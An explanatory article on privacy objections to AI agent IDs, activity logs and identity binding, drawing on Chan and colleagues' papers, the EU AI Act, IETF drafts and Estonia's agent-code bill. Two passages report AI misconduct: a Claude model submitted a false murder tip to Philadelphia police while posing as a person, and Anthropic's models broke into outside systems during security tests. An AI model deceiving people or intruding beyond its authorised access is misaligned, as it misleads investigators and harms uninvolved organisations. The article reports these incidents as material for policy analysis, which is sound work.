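# Privacy and civil-liberties objections to AI agent IDs and activity logs

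## What agent IDs and activity logs would record

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending requests to websites, with little human supervision. Researchers and governments have proposed that agents carry identifiers and that companies log what agents do, so that investigators can trace harm to someone responsible. Critics object that these records would also contain information about the people who use the agents, and that companies and states could use the records to track, rank or deter people who have done nothing wrong.

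Much of the debate starts from three papers by Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the main roles. The user gives the agent its instructions. The deployer is the organisation that runs the agent and offers it to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. A service provider maintains an outside system that the agent uses, such as an airline's booking site. Because the deployer runs the agent, it can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a service provider sees only its own dealings with the agent.

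In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add the idea of an instance, which is one running copy of an AI system, corresponding to one user and one history of interaction. A single chat session is roughly an instance. Thousands of people may use the same product at once, and their instances can behave quite differently because the users gave different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. Existing labels do not separate instances well. An API token, the code a customer's software presents to a service, usually identifies a user or device and works only at that service. A user account does not distinguish between the agents one person runs.

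### Three ways to observe an agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* covers three measures: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An identifier shows the other parties to an interaction that an agent is involved, and sometimes which one. The deployer attaches it to some of the agent's outputs, for example as a watermark in an image or an extra line at the top of a request to a website. Someone also has to decide who can read it, which for a payment could be the bank, the other party to the transaction, or both. An identifier can be as vague as a flag that some AI agent took part, or as specific as a unique code for one instance. It can also carry an "agent card", a file of further information. The many entries Chan and colleagues suggest for this card include past incidents involving the underlying system, the instance's goal, permissions and tools, the user, and any humans the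 agent has interacted with. Any recipient can store an identifier after reading it, though storage isn't required.

In real-time monitoring, the deployer or a service provider checks an agent's activity as it happens. Software usually does this, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. The monitor can flag an action, block it, or pause it until the user confirms, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. This requires no stored record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes harmful text messages without keeping the chat. When their paper appeared, some cloud companies already offered certain customers language models with monitoring but no stored logs, although Google's "no-logging" option still kept logs for 72 hours. Monitoring catches only problems that can be recognised immediately, such as a breach of a spending cap. If a hiring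 agent slowly skews a company's recruitment over several years, monitoring alone leaves investigators with no record to examine.

An activity log is a stored record of some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs. The deployer and each service provider would keep their own logs, which auditors, regulators or researchers could consult later. A log might hold only summaries, samples, or actions above some threshold of importance, or it might hold everything the agent did, possibly including its intermediate reasoning and its use of memory. Deployers and providers may have to keep logs after an agent instance has stopped, since harm can surface long afterward. If a user starts a new agent to continue an old one's task, an investigator may need to join the two sets of records.

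Chan and colleagues present these measures as a range of options, with more detail for riskier uses, and explicitly do not call for immediate implementation. They want further study of the measures and of how to limit their harms, including harms to privacy.

### The structure of an agent ID

In the later 2024 paper, an ID has two parts. The first is the identifier, a unique string that refers to one instance. In the basic version that Chan and colleagues sketch for deployers, this string joins a code for the system to a code for the instance, so anyone who reads it can tell which product is acting and in which session. The second part is the attributes, which are any further information about the instance. The ID can contain them or link to them.

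The paper tentatively suggests three attributes for a first version of an ID: a system card (a document describing the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of "ancestor" and "descendant" instances. The ancestor and descendant IDs matter because agents can start other agents. Suppose a user directs an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates a dozen sub-agents, some at other deployers, to place the calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, investigators can follow the links from any caller back to the original agent, then identify the user through that agent's deployer.

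A deployer can easily record a link between sessions when a user reopens an old one or branches off from an earlier answer, but it may miss the link when a user copies the text of one session into a new one. To catch that, the deployer would have to compare the contents of the user's sessions, which Chan and colleagues consider more invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high.

An ID is also of little use unless the recipient can check it. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing tools offer some protection: encrypted connections guard against tampering, digital signatures against forgery, and methods that tie an ID to a particular output against misuse of a genuine ID. None of them guarantees that the ID's attributes are accurate, since even an honest deployer can link to an outdated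 document.

The identifier alone reveals nothing about the user, but Chan and colleagues concede that other parts of the system could do so in several ways. They recommend "limited experimentation", mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact real people. Services could limit how many requests an agent without an ID may send, but Chan and colleagues say services should still let such agents in.

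### Binding an agent to a person

An agent has no legal personality, so a victim who knows which instance caused a loss still has nobody to sue. To address this, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Someone first authenticates an identity, by checking that a person or company is who they claim to be, and then links it to an agent, an instance or particular actions. The identity could be the user's, but it could also belong to an employer, or to an insurer that has agreed to take responsibility for some of what the agent does.

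Chan and colleagues stress that linking an identity to an agent does not mean publishing it. They compare this to car registration, where a plate connects a car to a driver through a registry. An agent's ID might likewise reveal only that some real person is responsible, while a trusted intermediary holds the name and releases it when needed, for example for legal action. Internet service providers already play a similar role when they hand over customer details in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be entitled to ask the intermediary for a name and under what conditions. They also doubt that anyone could link every small action, such as a mouse click, to an identity, and ask whether it would be better to link groups of actions. They acknowledge that even keeping an identity secret has a drawback, because someone must collect it first.

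### One flight booking, four arrangements

In an invented example, Ana asks her agent to find a flight from Lisbon to Oslo for under €250, arriving by ten in the morning, with an aisle seat because of her recent knee operation. She is going to a job interview that her employer does not know about. (The details resemble an example in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* by Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant (2026).) The agent searches four airlines, starts a second instance to look for hotels, and buys a ticket through a payment firm. A day later, Ana finds that she has paid for two identical tickets, and an investigator at a consumer agency takes up her complaint.

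The airline needs Ana's name for the ticket in any case, and the payment firm has her card details. The table shows what each arrangement would add to this. The last column assumes that the deployer logs everything and each company logs its own dealings with the agent.

| | Bare identifier | ID with attributes | ID bound to a person | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Which system and instance searched and bought | Deployer, past incidents, related instances; Ana's goal, if the card includes it | That a verified person is responsible; the name only if the design discloses it | Its own exchanges with the agent |
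| Payment firm | Which instance requested each charge | Deployer; any spending permission on the card | As for the airline | Both payment requests and its replies |
| Deployer | The instance, and Ana's account if it keeps a matching list | Everything it put in the ID | Ana's verified name, unless an intermediary holds it | Ana's instructions, all four searches, the hotel search, both purchases |
| Investigator | A code to take to the deployer | Whom to contact, and which other instances to examine | Ana's name, from whoever holds it, if the conditions for release are met | The steps that led to the second ticket |

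For a plane ticket, binding adds little because the airline already knows who the passenger is. It would change more at a service that Ana could otherwise use without giving her name, such as a discussion forum. Even with only the bare identifier, the airline can check it against the passenger list and link everything else the same instance searched for on its site to a named customer.

An investigator trying to explain the second ticket needs to know more than who Ana is. She may have asked for two tickets, the agent may have repeated its order after a slow reply, or a hidden instruction on a web page may have hijacked the agent. Only a fairly detailed log can distinguish between these possibilities, and that log also records the knee operation and the interview.

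### What European law already requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some companies to keep logs, though probably not Ana's deployer. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act mostly describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates, without specifying what they must contain. But for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

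Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its own work, so a company that offers an agent to the public will often count as a "provider" instead.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, the list does not include booking flights for consumers. A separate rule, Article 50, requires that people learn when they are dealing with an AI system, but *IDs for AI Systems* points out that they may still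 not know which one.

By contrast, Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to collect only the personal data that a stated purpose requires, and to keep them in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose lasts. *Visibility into AI Agents* acknowledges that its measures may fall under this law. A card may identify the user, and the log of an agent with access to someone's files may reproduce personal information from them. The GDPR does not forbid such logs. For a high-risk system, meeting the AI Act's six-month minimum would itself be a purpose. A deployer that logs an ordinary shopping agent needs another purpose, such as preventing fraud, and must show that each kind of data in the log serves it.

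### Standards work by late 2026

Many organisations were working on technical standards for AI by 2026. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists the International Organization for Standardization, the OpenID Foundation and the United Nations' telecommunications agency, among others. One of the more concrete texts on agent identification came from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way for automated software to sign its requests to websites. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google. Their September text replaced an earlier individual draft and belongs to an IETF working group, but it is still a draft, not a standard.

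An agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then recognise traffic linked to that address and log, slow or block it. A valid signature proves only that someone with the matching private key signed the request. It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request.

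This is much less specific than an ID for each instance, since one address can cover all of a deployer's customers. Meunier and Major leave authenticating human users out of the protocol and warn that a key tied to an individual could be used to track that person. Signing is voluntary, and the draft gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests as suspect.

Work on logs was at an earlier stage. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an individual draft from May, proposes audit records that would let someone reconstruct the "full chain from user intent to execution". In Ana's case, that chain would begin with her instructions. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF session on the subject. The request was refused in July, but the session took place in San Francisco in November as an exploratory meeting. The IETF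 agenda set aside time for "Logging vs Auditing" and "Privacy & Scope" and ruled out presentations of draft solutions.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources in April and found no single standard that covers an agent's identity from registration to accountability. Methods for proving which software is running were the most mature, but they found no deployed standard for tracing authority through a chain of sub-agents. Everyday practice was cruder still. They cite figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

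At the November meeting, two other IETF groups were still discussing the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one instance of it. Flanagan, who reported on the discussion, adds that a service may not need either, because it can check that an agent is authorized to perform an action without learning who gave that authority.

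## How agent records could expose, track and exclude their users

The case against agent records rests largely on the risk that they will reveal information about users, which their proponents concede. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues write that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about agents "might be tantamount to information about the users". They add that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through the deployer. Someone who books a flight, consults a clinic and applies for a job in person leaves a partial record with each of three organisations. If an agent does all three, the deployer handles everything, and a government could follow that person with the help of that one company. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse this position to surveil people's private lives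 without justification.

Running an agent without a deployer may not protect the user's privacy. Chan and colleagues consider asking cloud companies to watch for large deployments of agents that customers run themselves, but acknowledge that the companies might infer sensitive facts about those customers. A few firms dominate the cloud market, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.

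Even records that a company keeps only to maintain its software can be revealing. In *Minding Mindful Machines*, a brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, Berrick (2025) notes that agents may collect detailed data on how people interact with them. Some take screenshots of the user's browser to fill a shopping cart, and an observer could infer intimate details from them. The records may also cover people who never chose to use an agent. In *AI Snitches*, an open letter to six technology companies, the digital-rights campaign group Fight for the Future gives the example of an agent that books a holiday rental for a group of friends. The agent would need access to the user's messages to work out everyone's dates and preferences.

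### Tracking across services

A cookie is a short code that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads again on later visits. An advertising company whose software runs on thousands of sites can read its own cookie on each one and record which of them a browser has visited. Chan and colleagues say in *IDs for AI Systems* that agent IDs could allow the same kind of tracking. An ID need not contain anything about past interactions, because services can keep their own lists of the IDs they receive.

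Suppose that after booking her flight to Oslo, Ana reopens the same session twice that week. First she has the agent ask an Oslo clinic, without giving her name, whether it treats patients recovering from knee surgery. Then she has it ask a recruiter, again anonymously, what similar jobs pay. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reopened session should keep its original ID, because earlier incidents may still help explain its behaviour. The clinic and the recruiter would then receive the same ID as the airline, which has Ana's name. Anyone who obtained both the airline's and the clinic's records, by buying them or through a leak, could link her name to the medical question.

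An agent ID would work better than a cookie for tracking a user across services. A browser returns a cookie only to the party that set it, and the user can delete it. A deployer would send the agent's ID to every service the agent used, so any two services could compare records without having arranged it in advance. A user could start a new session for each errand to get a new ID each time, but any links between related sessions would also connect those IDs. The agent would also no longer remember what the user had told it in earlier sessions.

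Chan and colleagues expect long-running agent instances to reveal a lot about their users' preferences, and they worry that others could try to exploit this. Advertisers could try to get a particular person's agent to recommend their products, political groups could try to use it to sway that person's vote, and governments could try to impose rules on particular agents.

Flanagan adds that an agent's requests can reveal more than a browsing history does. A list of airline sites shows that someone was looking at flights, while an agent's instructions may also show what the person wanted to achieve, under what constraints, and which decisions they would delegate. Flanagan's other examples include people who use agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, who are looking for affordable housing, or who are working out whether they can afford to retire. No single service needs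 all of this information, but engineers are now designing ways for agents to communicate their users' intentions, prove their authority and leave records in several systems. Each of these could reveal more about the user to an observer.

So far this is a prediction based on experience with web tracking, and much depends on the design. For example, the signing method that the IETF is drafting can use one key for all of a deployer's customers, which would not single Ana out. Flanagan worries that the other information that services demand before they trust an agent could still identify its user.

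### Identification without a name

Records can identify someone even if no service shares an ID. Chan and colleagues point out that timestamps and details of an agent's activities, such as those in an incident report, could help an outsider work out who the user is. A report on Ana's duplicate booking might record that at 21:14 on 3 March, an agent bought two identical tickets from Lisbon to Oslo after its user asked for an aisle seat following a knee operation. The airline could find the booking in seconds. Ana's employer can't access bookings, but it may know who recently had knee surgery and who took the day of the flight off.

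How widely such a report circulates depends on what the ID links to. If it links to a database covering the whole system, Ana's case would be one among many. Chan and colleagues say that if future instances run for longer, it may be appropriate for an ID to link to the incidents of a single instance. Every service that received the ID could then read the incident history of one person's agent.

A record can also identify the wrong person if an attacker's agent sends spam or breaks into computers under someone else's ID. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed, and say investigators should probably not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

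### What courts and police can demand

An investigator can most easily trace an ID to a user if the deployer keeps a table matching IDs to accounts. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal this table, and that an overreaching government could force the deployer to reveal who uses a particular system.

The table can also be searched in either direction. An investigator with an ID from a fraudulent payment can ask which account it belongs to. An official who already has a name can ask for all of that person's IDs, then look for them in the records of clinics, forums and shops. An official can also collect the ID of every agent that visited a site about abortion or asylum and ask the deployers for the users' names. People who expect this may stop using agents for such lawful searches, a chilling effect.

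Courts have already ordered an AI company to keep and disclose conversations. In the copyright case that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order affected ordinary ChatGPT users, free and paying, and many developers who used OpenAI's models, but not ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu versions or developers whose contracts ruled out any storage. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to retain some of what it had already saved. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a further order that OpenAI give the plaintiffs 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

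Police have asked for AI conversations too. A US federal warrant that became public in October 2025 ordered OpenAI to provide information about the account behind two ChatGPT prompts. A suspect in an investigation into a child-abuse website had told an undercover agent that he typed them. Investigators were using known activity to identify the user behind it, and a table of agent IDs would make that kind of search routine.

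These cases concerned chat logs, and the courts did not rule on agents. But companies also store agents' logs, so a court could issue a similar order for them, and those logs would contain purchases, messages and other people's data as well as conversations. The *Times* case shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete records. The best-protected customers were those whose data OpenAI had agreed never to store, mostly businesses.

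Fight for the Future wants the data that people give their agents to be immune from subpoenas. Companies cannot grant themselves that immunity, but they can avoid holding the data. In its letter, the group also asks them to process the data on the user's own device wherever possible.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan would give the state its own register. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal for an "AI ID code" from Eesti.ai, a government advisory board. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*, the code would let software act for a person, company or institution without taking over all of their credentials, rights and data. This could protect privacy, because an agent with its own limited authority might see only Ana's tax return, while an agent that logs in as Ana can see and do whatever she can.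 The Estonian Government also promises, in *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, that others will be able to verify and audit what agents do.

In August, Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, described Estonia's plan as a modest one that would extend its existing systems for proving identity and delegating authority to cover software that acts for a user. Ilves was responding to international headlines that suggested Estonia was about to give bots legal rights, and wrote that the plan would create no new rights or legal personhood.

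By October the government had a draft law, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which draws on a report by the public broadcaster ERR. A person could register an "agent code", and a shared register would link it to that person so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The original plan covered companies as well as individuals and allowed each person several agents. The draft allowed only individuals to register at first, with one agent each, and the government would review the results before going further. Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, said the codes would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name.

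The best-documented criticism concerns security and comes from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and urged ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registering an agent does nothing to secure it. In Ansper's view, agents also need ways to authenticate themselves and sign documents that are as secure as an Estonian ID card, and overall security could fall if people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection. By the deadline, the State Chancellery had approved the draft, but no ministry or other government body had.

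ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports that Estonia's data-protection authority questioned what an entry in the register could prove. An entry can show that a user registered a code, but not that she gave a particular instruction or that nobody had hijacked her agent. If officials treated the entry as proof that she gave the instruction, they might hold her responsible for something she never asked her agent to do.

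These criticisms don't address tracking, which the limit of one agent per person could make worse. Every service that recorded a person's code would hold the same number, and the authorities could look that number up. An instance ID, by contrast, changes with each new session. The added exposure would depend largely on what the receiving services store. It would be small at a tax office, which already knows who has logged in, and greater if private websites began to ask for the code. A separate state project, RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, is studying how public services can verify an agent's authority and keep its actions traceable.

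Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. It would amend the Public Information Act, and parliament must pass it before it becomes law. According to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, the bill aims to tell a person's actions apart from an agent's and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics dismissed it as a PR stunt.

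### How a voluntary ID could become unavoidable

Registering an agent would be voluntary under the Estonian draft. But Chan and colleagues, who want IDs to stay optional at most services, describe how a voluntary ID could become hard to refuse.

IDs might first come to hold more information. A service that notices that abuse tends to come with certain patterns of activity has a reason to ask for data on those patterns, and could then rank users by their apparent risk. If fraud were more common among agents that make many purchases at night, a service that blocked those agents would also turn away nurses who shop after a late shift. Chan and colleagues compare this to abusive-language detectors that are biased against African American English. They add that excluding people for a trait could be unjust even if the trait does contribute to fraud.

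Life without an ID could become less convenient. Websites might slow down unidentified agents and demand an ID from any visitor that fails a test meant to tell humans from software. Other people's agents might refuse to deal with one without an ID, much as browsers warn users about websites without encrypted connections. Chan and colleagues note that encryption became the norm on the web without central enforcement, because browsers, search engines and other organisations pushed for it. If most online activity eventually takes place between agents with IDs, they say, people "may have no choice but to submit" to the drawbacks. The comparison with encryption is weaker on privacy, because an agent ID could expose the person using the web, whereas a website's certificate contains nothing about its readers.

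People who run agents on their own computers would be among the first affected. Unless they could easily get an ID, they would have to use a deployer or lose access to services that require IDs. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues consider what might happen if important services accepted only agents from certified deployers. Those deployers might log far more than necessary or offer agents that work poorly in a user's language, and users would have few alternatives.

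Some services may also want to single out agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Flanagan observes that agents threaten some business models when they compare prices and complete purchases without their users seeing an advertisement. A shop that can recognise such agents can slow them down or turn them away.

### Exempting personal agents

Some critics would require IDs for agents that work for businesses and governments but not for those that work for private individuals. They argue that institutions hold power over individuals and already accept inspection, as airlines and restaurants do. A personal agent may hold information about its user's illnesses, travel and relationships, and anyone who certified the agent as safe might have to read all of it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. In their example, an auditor who checks that nobody has hijacked an agent sees the agent's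 entire interaction history.

Chan and colleagues' earlier paper goes part of the way towards this proposal. It says that visibility into business uses may matter more than visibility into personal ones, and that the law could impose duties on companies above a certain size. Estonia, by contrast, is starting with individuals and may add companies later.

The exemption is weak because private individuals can also do serious harm. Chan and colleagues expect capable agents to help people without expertise carry out damaging projects that once required skill and time. In their example of a telephone scam, a single user starts the scam and could claim the exemption by describing the agent as personal. The line between personal and professional use is also blurred for honest people, such as a freelance translator whose agent both answers clients and books dentist appointments.

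In the telephone case, though, an exemption may hinder investigations only modestly. Chan and colleagues admit that police could often trace the callers through their internet providers instead, and that IDs might only speed up investigations that were already possible. Tracing callers this way works only if the phone company recorded their internet addresses, and police may need a warrant.

Basing ID requirements on what an agent does may be more practical than basing them on whom it works for. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the number of services that require IDs and prioritizing high-risk ones, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. Under that rule, a private person's agent would need an ID to order a pathogen, but Ana's agent could still ask the clinic her question without one.

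## The case for identifying agents, and the proposed safeguards

### Finding someone responsible

Supporters of agent IDs argue first that a person harmed by an agent needs someone to complain to, report or sue. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues add that people may be more willing to deal with agents if they know that someone is accountable for the agents' actions, much as passengers accept rides from strangers because an app has checked the drivers' identities. Identification also makes it harder for one person to pose as many people. Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

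The telephone scam in *IDs for AI Systems* is the most detailed example of how IDs might help. Police could follow the links between sub-agents back to the user, though Chan and colleagues concede that this might only save investigators time. A scammer could also choose a deployer that issues no IDs, or run the agents at home. Chan and colleagues respond that the phone company could demand an ID before connecting a call, which would be stricter than their general advice to let in agents without IDs.

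IDs may be more useful for stopping an agent than for finding its user. In another of their scenarios, an agent that recommends films and products malfunctions, spams discussion forums and overloads websites. Each site can block the agent, but the agent can then move to another site. If every site reports the same ID to the deployer, the deployer can see that the complaints concern a single agent and shut it down. This works without the user's name, but only if the deployer responds.

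### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a website where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the model as posing as a person who might have information. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police found the tip in the site's records only after Anthropic notified them. It had been marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

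An ID that named the deployer could have shown the police in July that software had sent the tip and that Anthropic was running it. They would not have had to wait 81 days for the company to tell them. But the site would have needed a way to read IDs, and someone would have had to look at a message marked as spam. The ID would not have stopped the agent from submitting the form unless the site rejected agents altogether.

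The incident happened during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, so there was no outside customer to find. Police could have traced the tip with the company's name alone, without an ID binding the agent to a private person. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, police would have needed Anthropic's help to identify the customer.

A site for murder tips also should not require everyone to give their name, because witnesses may fear reprisals. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can threaten people's safety and deter whistleblowers. A flag showing only that an AI agent sent a message would help the police sort tips without exposing witnesses.

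Stored records have helped Anthropic find more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in transcripts the first scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe.

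Monitoring without stored records would not have made this search possible months later. But many of the records came from evaluations and training runs, so the case for keeping them does not automatically extend to records of customers' private errands. The search also shows how easily a company could use AI to go through millions of people's logs.

### Calls to end anonymity

Some companies want every agent to have an identified owner. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the principle of "no anonymous agents" to leading vendors of identity software, citing Okta, Ping Identity, Descope and authID. Their products register each agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation, and let the operator audit what it does. The vendors have a commercial interest in the principle, and the paper treats their material as evidence of industry practice, not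 of a consensus among researchers.

Officials and policy researchers have made narrower proposals. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants a common identity system that covers agents as well as people and devices. Cossa was discussing government systems, where anonymity has little place. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a think-tank paper with funding from Microsoft, recommends ways to trace agents' identities and actions "across time and systems". Investigators could then reconstruct how authority passed from one agent to another. This would create the linkability that privacy critics fear, even though it would not require a public name for every agent.

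He and colleagues make a legal argument for traceability. Watching agents, tracking their reputations and blocking dangerous actions can all reduce harm, but none of these gives a victim someone to sue. A lawsuit requires a reliable way to trace an action to a legal person. They apply this argument only to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, so it gives no reason to identify someone whose agent asks a clinic a question. It also does not require businesses to see anyone's name.

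### Collecting less and restricting access

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes scaling data collection to the risk of an agent's activities. An agent that trades shares might face rules at least as strict as those for human traders, while the deployer of Ana's travel agent might record only its payments. Thieves, courts and advertisers cannot obtain her medical details from a deployer that never stored them. However, someone has to judge the risk in advance. If a seemingly harmless agent causes serious damage, the deployer may have kept too little data for investigators to explain it.

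With real-time monitoring, a deployer could block Ana's second ticket without storing anything. This reduces the damage from leaks and later demands for data, but the deployer still sees her activity as it happens, and a court could order it to start keeping records. Chan and colleagues also suggest that users could request human review when a monitor stops their agent. The reviewer would need at least a brief record of what the agent was trying to do.

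Where records exist, a data trust could let users, or representatives who answer to them, decide how others may use the data. This could prevent a deployer from selling Ana's travel history or using it for advertising without permission. A trust would not by itself protect the data from hackers, and a court could order the trust to disclose it. Users would also depend on the representatives to resist pressure from companies and governments.

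Chan and colleagues would also limit how detailed the records are and how many of them an outside party can see. Records can be aggregated into statistics, de-identified by removing users' identities, or left identifiable. An outside party might get all the records, only the results of approved searches, or particular records for which it gives a compelling reason. Each party should get the minimum it needs for a legitimate purpose. A regulator that wants to know how often agents buy duplicate tickets needs only totals, and a researcher studying the causes could search de-identified logs. The investigator handling Ana's complaint needs only her log, in identifiable form.

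These limits make it harder to browse through people's lives, but they do not remove the risk. Details such as Ana's knee operation may still identify her in a de-identified log. An approved search can also be too broad. For example, a filtered query for every agent that contacted an abortion clinic could expose thousands of people.

Chan and colleagues propose that anyone requesting an investigation of a specific user show a compelling need, get approval from a third-party adjudicator, or both. Independent approval matters most when a government makes the request, because a deployer that depends on that government for licences or contracts may be reluctant to refuse. An adjudicator could reject the clinic search while allowing access to the log of one suspected fraudster. The protection depends on how independent the adjudicator is and how narrowly the law defines a compelling need.

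Chan and colleagues accept that regulators may sometimes need routine access to identifiable records. They cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects personal information on traders above a certain size so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. Reviewing each request would not limit that kind of collection, so the limit has to come from the size threshold.

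### Protecting people in statistics

Even totals can reveal what one person's agent did. If a deployer reports that 412 users' agents contacted a clinic, then reports 413 after Ana joins, anyone who knows she was the only new user can infer that her agent contacted the clinic. Chan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, a method that adds carefully chosen random noise to statistics.

The standard definition compares two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data and the other does not. A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

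Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65.

For a count, a common method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. The distribution's scale is the largest change one person can make to the count, divided by ε. This scale is also the average size of the error.

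A regulator might ask how many agents bought plane tickets last week, when the true total is 1,200. If each user has one agent, a person can change the count by at most 1, so the noise scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the reported number will be within about 6 of the true one 95% of the time. If a user may run ten agents, protecting that user requires a scale of 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20, and the margin grows to about 60. The regulator could still use a total near 1,200 with that margin, but a count of 30 would be almost worthless.

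A scale of 2 would still protect each agent as intended, but the factor for a user with ten agents would rise to e^5, or about 148. Counting users instead of agents would make a scale of 2 sufficient again, but the deployer would need to know which agents belong to the same person. A count across several deployers could require them to link their customers' identities. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, because the values of ε add up.

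An investigator cannot use differential privacy to find out whether Ana's agent ordered the second ticket. The answer is either 0 or 1, and noise with an average size of 2 hides it. Other methods that satisfy the definition have the same problem, because the result must be almost as likely without Ana's data as with it. With ε = 0.5, an investigator who began with even odds could become at most 62% confident. Investigating one person therefore requires that person's records, though differential privacy still protects people in reports about how agents behave in general.

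### Keeping services open to everyone

Limits on data do not help people who cannot use a service because their agents have no ID. To reduce this risk, Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, which would let companies learn where IDs are useful before anyone requires them. They concede that malicious users may not take part. They also expect the experience to help governments turn the standards into rules, so optional IDs may later become mandatory.

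People who run their own agents could get IDs from a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. They would not have to pay a deployer or give it their data. But scammers could also get these IDs easily, and an ID would be little evidence of how an agent behaves.

More ambitious certificates can be misleading. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. It cites a 2009 finding that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Inspecting an agent more thoroughly could avoid this, but might expose its user's history to the inspector.

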